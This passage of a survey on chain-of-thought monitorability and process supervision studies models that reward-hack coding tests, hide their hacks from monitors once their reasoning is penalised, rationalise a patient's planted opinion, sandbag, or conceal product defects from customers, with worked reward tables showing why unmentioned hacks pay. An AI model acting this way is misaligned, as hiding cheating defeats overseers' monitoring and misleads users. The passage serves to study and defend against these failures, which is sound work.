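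The models had 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and both had already learned to write long reasoning before the experiment. The study therefore cannot show what happens in the largest training runs or while a model is first learning to reason. The early figures are also somewhat generous, since they are the best results from the first 300 updates.

### Reasoning without written steps

By late 2026, the main concern was that models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they follow instructions about what their reasoning contains. An improvement in either ability is a warning sign. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.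 The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before any reinforcement learning.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 0.5, its perplexity is 2.

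The link makes sense because some text leaves out the working. A model has to do the arithmetic internally to predict the "374" in a solution that states the three distances and then gives the answer. If this explanation is right, ordinary progress in pretraining will tend to make written steps less necessary, whatever reward is used afterwards. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning. It still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

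GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fits this expectation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol monitoring both. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor at most lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. On three sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

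On two others it did not. One of them adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, much like the sum in the professor example. Longer reasoning does not solve this problem, because the extra text can justify the answer without mentioning what influenced it.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. On two sets of tasks the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the planted influence. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to errors in the monitor's judgements of Sol.

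The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics without written reasoning. It measured the model's time horizon, meaning the time people need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. AISI had limited time and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

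The trend extends beyond this comparison. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a fragile opportunity and asked developers to measure and report monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored that paper.

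### When rewarding steps reaches the process

Process supervision influences a model's reasoning most when the model cannot do the task without writing. The model computes each new step partly from the text so far, so a reward that makes the false sum in the bird problem less likely also changes the text it uses to compute later steps. According to Xiong and colleagues, research at Google DeepMind by Emmons and colleagues found that models are easier to monitor on tasks that require multi-step computation. Astra's results are consistent with this. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it needed written reasoning to solve and told it to keep the work hidden. A monitor that could read everything detected the work every time.

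Even then, the steps may show the calculation but omit the reason for choosing it. A process reward model would not detect this, because it gives a valid argument the same score whether the argument produced the answer or was written to justify it afterwards. In mathematics this may do little harm, because an argument for a wrong answer usually contains a mistake that the scorer can find. But a health question may have several defensible answers, and a model influenced by the patient's opinion could support any of them with steps that are individually sound.

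When a model doesn't need the written steps to reach its answer, rewarding them mainly trains it to write better explanations. These can still be valuable, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, and a scorer can choose among finished solutions without information about how the model produced them. The safety argument, however, requires the steps to reflect how the model reached its answer, because Ought and others wanted to reward steps to control that process.

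Developers can estimate how much a model relies on its written steps by having it answer without them. If its success rate falls from 90% to 10%, most of its successes depend on the written work. If it falls only to 85%, step rewards may be shaping text that the model could do without. The result may differ between models. By AISI's figures, Sol usually needed written steps to solve a competition problem that takes people ten minutes, while Astra would probably solve one without them.

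## Whether to reward the written reasoning of models trained on results

In 2023, the advice to developers who wanted safer reasoning models was to reward good reasoning steps. Many safety researchers now advise leaving the written reasoning out of the reward, so that it stays informative about what the model is doing. Developers may not be able to correct the reasoning through rewards and still use it as evidence.

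Suppose a coding model writes that it will make the program recognise the test inputs instead of fixing the bug. Someone grading the reasoning step by step would mark that line down, while a monitor would use it to catch the model cheating. If training penalises the line, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing that it plans to.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should train only on the final output and never on anything they use to check for misbehavior, because training on a check would teach the model to defeat it.

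The position paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, is less absolute. It argues that when training rewards only results, the reasoning can contain things that rewards discourage in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. It gives two reasons why a model might write such things down:

- Necessity: in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the writing.
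- Propensity: models often write out their thinking even when they could manage without it.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to use measurements of monitorability in their decisions, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. But they say developers might accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision dramatically improved alignment. They warn that a firm commitment to protect written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

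### What happened when Google penalised reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
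| Signs of hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

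Such a penalty can reward a model for not mentioning a hack in its reasoning. In a hypothetical example, an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 40% of the time and a hack always passes. The model gets 1 point for passing and loses 0.8 if the grader notices a hack. The grader notices 90% of hacks that the reasoning mentions, but only 20% when it has to judge from the code alone.

| Attempt | Average reward if the grader sees the reasoning | Average reward if it does not |
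|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hack, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A model gets the most reward by hacking without mentioning it if the grader sees its reasoning. Hacking is still rewarded when the grader doesn't see the reasoning, but leaving it unmentioned adds no reward.

Google's comparison run fits this account. Google hid the reasoning in this otherwise similar run, and hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in that wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, because models often exploit a flawed reward more as training continues, whether or not anyone grades their reasoning. Both runs were small, so the numbers may not carry over to a leading model.

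In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had earlier found that penalising bad intentions in the reasoning can improve behaviour when optimisation is light, but teaches models to hide those intentions when it is heavy. The example suggests why the amount of optimisation matters. A model that has never tried an unmentioned hack will first move towards honest attempts, because they get 0.40 and a hack it mentions gets 0.28. It learns to hide its hacks only after it happens to try an unmentioned one and gets 0.84.

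### Rewards that affect reasoning in different ways

Google's penalty discouraged a model from admitting misconduct. A process reward model for mathematics discourages mistakes, which may have quite different effects. The evidence about monitorability is uneven:

| Pressure on the reasoning | Evidence about monitorability |
|---|---|
| Penalty for stated bad intentions | Models disclosed less in Google's run and OpenAI's experiments |
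| Reward for valid mathematical steps | These studies did not test it |
| Reward for style or language | DeepSeek measured the effect on accuracy, not on monitorability |
| Penalty for length | Monitorability fell moderately in one study |
| Spillover from rewards on the answer | Some experiments found it, but its size in production models is unknown |

Rewarding valid steps may do less harm. In the bird problem, a lower score for adding all three flights makes the correct subtraction more likely, which also earns the reward for the answer, so hiding its method would not earn the model more reward. In the coding example, by contrast, the model scores better by falsely saying that it is fixing the bug than by honestly stating its bad plan.

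This problem can arise even in mathematics. A model that writes "the pattern suggests 374, so I'll guess that" has described its method accurately, but a scorer that checks validity would mark the guess down. The model could then learn to work the problem out properly, or to guess and then invent a derivation. Korbak and colleagues say that process supervision might make reasoning less faithful, whether it targets valid steps, style, length or inoffensive content, and they call for research on the trade-offs.

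*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested a length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B. A judging model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how completely and readably it explained the output. Over 200 training steps, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems.

Rewards can also change reasoning that is not itself graded. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. People who rate answers may have seen the reasoning, which could influence the ratings used to train a reward model. Developers may also use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, which over many runs could favour models whose hacks are harder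 to spot.

According to Anwar and colleagues, Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising outputs can teach a model to obscure its reasoning even on unfamiliar tasks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that rewarding the wrong thing can itself make reasoning less informative. Hiding the reasoning from graders therefore removes only one cause of obscure or uninformative reasoning.

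### Company policies and accidents

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they avoid training directly on written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accidental run to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In an OpenAI article on whether models can control their reasoning, Korbak, Carroll and Baker repeat the company's commitment not to directly optimise the reasoning of its leading models. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought.

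The companies have not always followed these policies. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May 2026, reports that graders saw the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models during parts of the models' training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy.

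Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the findings, mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The evidence counts against a large effect but does not rule out a narrow one. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked down only those, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goals without any change in its overall monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed this kind of disclosure at perhaps 3%.

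Even a small exposure is hard to dismiss because these training runs are so large. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and OpenAI's tests could have missed an effect on 1% of those scores. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, up to 1.5 billion of them could have been in attempts whose reward depended on the reasoning.

Anthropic has had at least three such cases. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the error that exposed reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the earlier Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to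 avoid this. This is hard to reconcile with the system card's description of a continuing practice.

Redwood suggests that Anthropic could have caught the largest error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one that does. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. Developers can look for rarer errors automatically by changing only the reasoning in many finished attempts and checking whether the reward changes.

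In its risk report on Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training and monitoring, among other processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The consequences also depend on how much a company relies on reading the reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report relies on monitorability much less.

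### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the output, without judging whether its steps are good. For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* pieces of reasoning *z* and outputs *o*. The reward for attempt *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. On average, this estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, or how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other.

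Suppose one of four attempts at the bird problem subtracts the northward flight and answers 374. If that answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning in each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.3, so the reward for a one-token answer is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If 374 is equally likely after all four, the reasoning gives no information about the answer and the reward is zero.

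A model could also raise this reward by inventing a code, such as writing "marinade" whenever it is about to answer 446. To discourage this, the method limits how far training can change the probability of an output given a particular piece of reasoning. It also caps the rewards of the most informative quarter of attempts, so training concentrates on the rest. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

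In one experiment, the researchers started with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. Hidden tests then showed which solutions were real:

| Further training | Hacks | Real solutions | Hacks that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for long reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
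| Reward for informative reasoning | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| The same, without the limit on changed meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Longer reasoning explains little of the gain, since the model rewarded for length wrote about as much. When the researchers had the original model write code from the new model's reasoning, most of the gain in real solutions remained. The training therefore improved the behaviour mainly by changing the reasoning, although nobody judged the individual steps.

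The method also helped with other kinds of damage. In a second experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers and to obscure its reasons. The method cut its rate of denying defects from 55.6% to 24.5% and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. For the model trained to reason briefly, the method restored 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the token savings.

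It also made a model with no induced fault easier to monitor. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, a monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became slightly shorter.

The largest recoveries came from models that researchers had deliberately damaged, and Anwar and colleagues do not know how well the gains would last through further training or a determined attempt to evade monitoring. The reward also measures only whether the reasoning predicts the output, so reasoning can score well without giving the real cause. For example, if a model answers 446 because a professor suggested it, a false sum that ends in 446 can earn a high reward without mentioning the professor.

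Rewarding a monitor's accuracy more directly has its own problems. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the model +4 when the monitor correctly detects a target behaviour, −2 when the monitor is wrong, and 0 when it correctly finds nothing. One target behaviour is sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. A model therefore gets a higher reward for deliberately giving a wrong answer and revealing that it did so than for giving a right one. The paper warns that the reward does not guarantee that the model will keep its general accuracy.

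An earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and others, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), used the mutual-information reward during ordinary training on coding tasks. Adding only a monitor's penalty delayed hacking but did not prevent it, while adding the mutual-information reward kept hacking substantially lower. The result held with a different monitor.

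### Where research effort should go

The first argument for more work on process supervision is that nobody can check the results of some tasks, such as thirty-year forecasts, so training on results alone can't provide a reward for them. Supervising steps might also catch invalid arguments and hacks that earn the full reward when only the result counts. Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising reasoning could make models reason more safely and help with tasks that are hard to evaluate.

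Critics can reply that step rewards may increasingly improve only the written explanation, because leading models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. Step labels and repeated retraining of the scorer are also expensive, and the money could instead fund better tests, better monitors or research on what makes reasoning informative.

Lost candour seems the most serious objection because it is hard to notice. Developers can see when a process reward model makes a policy worse at mathematics, because accuracy falls, but if it trains the policy to stop mentioning its hacks, the reasoning looks better than before. Redwood adds that companies sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass the habit on. But it also warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from reasoning, since this inheritance and spillover from rewards on outputs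 may matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

A compromise is to supervise answers, proofs and actions closely without rewarding or penalizing the private reasoning that precedes them. DeepSeek's proof-writing model works roughly this way, because its verifier checks every step of the finished proof but none of the reasoning that led to it. In coding, a reviewer could inspect the changes to a program as well as run the tests. In the hypothetical coding task, a grader that detected 80% of hacks from the code alone would cut the average reward for hacking to 0.36, below the 0.40 for an honest attempt. The model would then gain nothing by leaving a hack out of its reasoning.

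This works best when the finished product contains enough of the work to judge, as a proof does. A medical recommendation may not, and if the model must submit a justification with it, training pushes that justification to look good, as it does any graded text. The effects of training on the output can also spill over into the reasoning. The Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into writing than OpenAI's do, largely because they do not distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, so training on answers also shapes the thinking.

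Korbak and colleagues allow an exception for process supervision that depends on how much it improves alignment and how much it reduces monitorability, which researchers have rarely measured together. To measure both directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one only for its answers and the other for both its answers and valid steps. They could then give both copies tasks with planted hints and flawed tests, and compare how often each one cheats and how often its written reasoning reveals the cheating.

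## Step supervision in code, science and agent tasks

In mathematics, a step is a line of text, and a bad one harms nothing outside the solution. Many language models now work as agents, which act through software over many turns, so a step may be an edit to a program, a web search or an experiment. Some of these steps have effects outside the task. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of buying a non-refundable plane ticket. A developer can sample eight solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the best, but an agent that makes eight attempts at a booking may buy eight tickets, so the developer needs a way to compare possible actions before the agent takes one. An agent can also change its own feedback, for instance by editing the tests that check its code. Uesato and colleagues hoped process-based feedback would discourage this kind of tampering.

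### Tests for the finished program and for each edit

Code is the easiest of these areas to judge by results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, an agent changes a project's code and a program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward wherever tests exist, and other signals only as support.

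Tests have limits as a reward. An agent may take a hundred actions and get a single pass or fail for all of them. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds that incomplete tests can pass a wrong fix, and unreliable tests can pass a fix on one run and fail it on another.

Partial credit for programs is easy to exploit. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a small model earned 1 point for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but gave a wrong output. The partial reward rose faster than the full one, and some of the model's programs ignored the problem and printed "0". Other researchers score parts of a program. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a method that labels each line by compiling altered versions of the program, then trains a PRM on the labels. *Beyond Binary* (2026) warns that learned scorers for code take extra computation and can fail to reflect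 whether the program works.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, avoid a learned scorer by running the real tests after every edit. Let *p* be the share of the failing tests that now pass, and *b* the share of the previously passing tests that now fail. The state of the code is worth

Φ = *p* − 0.1 (if any test has broken) − 0.5*b*,

and an edit earns a reward in proportion to the change in Φ. Suppose a bug makes four tests fail while 200 others pass. An edit that fixes two tests but breaks ten raises Φ from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375. Repairing the ten adds another 0.125. As in reward shaping, an agent gains nothing by breaking working code and then repairing it.

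A search does not change any test results, so the method credits it in two other ways. The agent gets a small reward the first time it finds or reads a file that the reference solution changes. Each step also receives a fraction of later rewards, so a search three steps before a successful edit gets 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 15%, of that edit's reward. The tests run on a second copy of the project while the agent keeps working, which adds about two seconds per attempt. This is possible because a developer can copy a code repository, but it would not work for an airline's booking system, which a developer can't copy.

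Han and colleagues instead have a language model write a rubric for each bug that says which files should matter, what kind of change to expect and how long the work should take. A reward model scores the whole attempt against the rubric, giving *s* between 0 and 1. The reward is (1 − γ)*s* if the tests fail and γ + (1 − γ)*s* if they pass. Because γ is above one half, any attempt that passes the tests gets a higher reward than any that fails. If γ were 0.7, for example, a failed attempt would get at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7.

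Both teams compared their method with reinforcement learning on test results alone:

| Extra signal | Test set | Tests alone | With extra signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests after each edit, files found | SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| Tests after each edit, files found | SWE-bench Pro | 34.7% | 39.3% |
| Rubric, 30-billion-parameter model | SWE-bench Verified | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Rubric, 4-billion-parameter model | SWE-bench Verified | 36.2% | 38.9% |

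The first two rows are the best evidence here that step rewards work better than result rewards, because no stronger model supplied the judgements. But the method uses information that a pass or fail result leaves out, including which files the reference solution changes. Without the credit for finding files, it still scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

The rubric result is harder to interpret. All the steps in an attempt share one score, so the score is not really a step reward. The rubrics and many of the preferences came from MiniMax 2.5, which fixes 75.8% of these bugs by itself, according to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). Part of the gain may therefore come from the knowledge of a stronger coding model.

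### Guiding a software agent as it works

Step scores can also help an agent choose its next action without any further training. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, had a four-billion-parameter model score each action that a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model picked one. These are the results for the agent MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified:

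| What the verifier checked | Bugs fixed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Three complete attempts, keeping one | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Every step, using the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, using an untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Doubtful steps, using an untrained small model | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| Doubtful steps, using a trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 |

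The best method fixed about nine more bugs out of 500 than no checking, which is close to the variation between runs. The researchers also used 202 benchmark tasks to choose the score below which an action counted as doubtful. The gain is more convincing for a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because they did not tune that cut-off for it. Its score rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These costs exclude the cost of running the small model.

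The small model was trained on judgements by GPT-5.6, but the untrained version had already produced most of the gain. Training mainly reduced the share of steps the model checked, from 12.6% to 3.4%. In a preliminary experiment, checking worked best when the researchers limited it to the final phase of each attempt, where judging a step is similar to judging the result.

A poor step scorer can make an agent worse. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) trained a PRM on rules of thumb, such as rewarding an agent for opening a relevant file or avoiding repetition. An agent fixed 51 of 100 bugs with the PRM's guidance and 57 without it, and the guidance nearly doubled the cost. The six-bug difference could be chance, but the rewards barely distinguished success from failure, averaging 0.489 on the bugs the agent fixed and 0.482 on the others.

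Han and colleagues had much more success when they used their rubric scorer at every step. Their larger model's score rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. That was slightly better than running several complete attempts in parallel (69.9%), and it took little more than half the time. Their agent was weaker than the model behind the rubrics, so it had more to gain from guidance. All of these agents also score well below the best available. Cui and colleagues list a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, so a step scorer could add little to the best agents' results on this test.

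### A sensible search that finds nothing

When an agent searches for information, the value of the search depends partly on luck. Suppose someone asks when the Victoria Bridge in a small town opened, and the answer is 1931. The agent first searches the town's archive, which has no record of the bridge. It then searches for "Victoria Bridge" without the town's name, opens a page about a different bridge that also opened in 1931, and gives that year. The chances of success below are hypothetical:

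| Step | Reward for the result | Judged on what the agent knew | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the archive, finds nothing | 1 | good | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 |
| Searches carelessly, reads about the wrong bridge | 1 | bad | 1.0 − 0.3 = +0.7 |
| Answers 1931 | 1 | bad | 0 |

The outcome reward treats all three steps alike. Measuring progress is worse here, because it penalises the sensible search and gives the careless one the most credit.

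The archive search was still the right decision. Suppose archives hold the date for 70% of similar questions, and the agent always answers correctly when they do. Searching them then gives a chance of success of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, up from 0.6. If the careless search finds the right year for only 10% of similar questions, choosing it lowers the chance from 0.3 to 0.1. Over many questions, the luck would average out and training would favour the archive search.

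Repeating the same question doesn't help, however, because this archive will be empty every time. GRPO compares attempts at one problem, so the careless search will look better. Rollouts from the empty archive would give the same misleading label. A judge who considers only what the agent knew at the time avoids this problem, but needs another way to tell a sensible search from a careless one.

### Step labels for web and tool use

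Kim and colleagues use checklists for this. People demonstrated tasks on real websites, GPT-4o turned each task into a list of subgoals, and other models supplied alternative actions to serve as bad examples. The resulting PRM, Web-Shepherd, writes a checklist for a new task and scores each proposed action by averaging

P("yes") + 0.5 × P("in progress")

over the items. If three items score 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, the action scores 0.5. An item such as "look in a local source" would give the archive search some credit even though it found nothing.

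In a test on 165 web tasks, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at a time and took the one a judge scored highest. Its success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.6% when the judge was Web-Shepherd, an eight-billion-parameter model, but only to 24.2% when GPT-4o-mini scored its own actions with a checklist. Web-Shepherd also raised GPT-4o's success rate from 31.5% to 39.4%, so its benefit did not come simply from being a stronger model. The researchers did not compare Web-Shepherd with a judge trained on outcomes or use it to train an agent.

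Web-Shepherd's errors often came from failing to predict what an action would do. For example, it gave a low score to scrolling down when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses this with a second model that predicts the page each action would lead to. The resulting judge beat Web-Shepherd and was competitive with WebArbiter, a 2026 successor that reasons from principles instead of a checklist.

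Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that actions are often not clearly right or wrong, since an agent that clicks the wrong button can usually go back. Their PRM predicts the chance of success after each action, and training also penalises it for misjudging how much that chance changed. Training adjusts each prediction towards the predictions for later steps and the final result, without running new rollouts. If the PRM gives one action 0.4 and the next 0.7, training will tend to raise the 0.4.

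They compared this PRM with an ORM in beam search, using a three-billion-parameter agent:

| Task | ORM | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping on a simulated website | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| Following instructions in a grid world | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Crafting objects in a text game | 43.3% | 56.7% |

This is a clear gain over an outcome-trained judge, although beam search favours the PRM because the ORM was trained to judge only finished attempts. The PRM's labels came entirely from results, so the experiment is evidence for better credit assignment but not for a separate standard of what makes a step good. This PRM could still reward the careless search that succeeded by luck. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes another method called AgentPRM, which does use rollouts. Three-billion-parameter agents trained with it outperformed GPT-4o baselines on ALFWorld, a set of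 simulated household tasks.

Rollouts are less practical on the live web. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that using them to label a search agent's steps can require returning to earlier states and running many more searches. It also argues that "correct" and "incorrect" are poor labels for the quality of a search, and instead scores searches against a reusable pool of written criteria.

Many teams have a general language model judge the steps. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes Atom-Searcher, which uses a 30-billion-parameter model not specifically trained for judging, and warns that agents can exploit such step scores. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compared 20 models' judgements of tool-using agents' steps with human labels. The models could rate steps too favourably and had trouble recognising neutral ones, a category that would probably include the empty archive search.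 Even so, combining step judgements with result scores picked better attempts than using result scores alone.

### Data analysis and transfer between subjects

A PRM that works in mathematics may fail elsewhere. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three PRMs, including Qwen's 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM, on a subset of DABStep, a set of data analysis tasks. Each PRM chose among an agent's attempts, and none beat a majority vote.

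The researchers found two main causes. First, PRMs missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map of deforestation. The program had saved the image without an error, but the zone was missing. Second, the PRMs penalised useful exploration. An agent that guesses a column name in an unfamiliar file may get an error message, but it learns something about the file and can correct itself on the next step.

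The team's own model, DataPRM, can run code to inspect the data before it scores a step, and it has a third score for mistakes the agent can correct. With four billion parameters, it improved agents by 7.2% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.3% on DABStep when it chose among their attempts. It also outperformed a 235-billion-parameter model that judged its own work, so size does not explain the gain. Qiu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with DataPRM beat training on results alone on two further tests.

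*VersaPRM* (2025) tries to overcome the limits of mathematics PRMs by training on synthetic reasoning from many subjects. It reports that this PRM can improve answer selection across those subjects, but leaves open whether it would help train a policy. Lee and colleagues' comparison across 14 subjects is a reason for caution, because outside mathematics their PRM classifier did no better than an ORM.

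### Medicine, and judges that nobody can check

Med-PRM, a medical PRM that Yun and colleagues released in 2025, checks each step of a clinical argument against retrieved guidelines and medical literature, so the standard for each step does not depend on the final answer. For example, a guideline can show that a dose is too high even if the diagnosis turns out to be right. Guidelines are less helpful when it is unclear whether they apply to an unusual patient.

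Med-PRM was the specialised model that flagged too many correct steps in *MedPRMBench*. The test treated Med-PRM as judging a step correct if it gave the step a probability of at least 0.5, and the researchers did not adjust this cut-off. With a lower cut-off, Med-PRM would have accepted more correct steps but also more incorrect ones. The result therefore reflects Med-PRM's verdicts at that cut-off more than its ability to rank correct steps above incorrect ones.

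Medical test questions have answer keys, so researchers can check whether a judge's preferred arguments lead to the right answers. A real patient may recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice, and tests may never expose a silent error in a scientific analysis. In such cases, developers can compare a step judge only with other judges. If the judge was trained on a stronger model's judgements, agreement with that model shows that it copied them well, not that they were right. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may have inherited its teacher's biases, but they could still check the finished code by running it.

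Developers could test a judge on tasks where results are available and then use it on tasks where they are not. This assumes that good steps look similar in both kinds of task. The PRMs that treated a wrong column name as a failure show how that assumption can fail. Qiu and colleagues noticed the problem only because their data analysis tasks had known answers.

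## Accountability for procedure and for results among people

Organisations have long had to judge people whose results arrive late, depend partly on luck or never become clear. Psychologists who study this distinguish process accountability, in which people expect to justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they expect to answer for how it turned out.

Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, describes how experimenters create each kind of accountability. For process accountability, they tell participants in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning, in writing or in an interview. For outcome accountability, they ask participants to justify the result or just evaluate them on it.

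### Judging a decision by how it turned out

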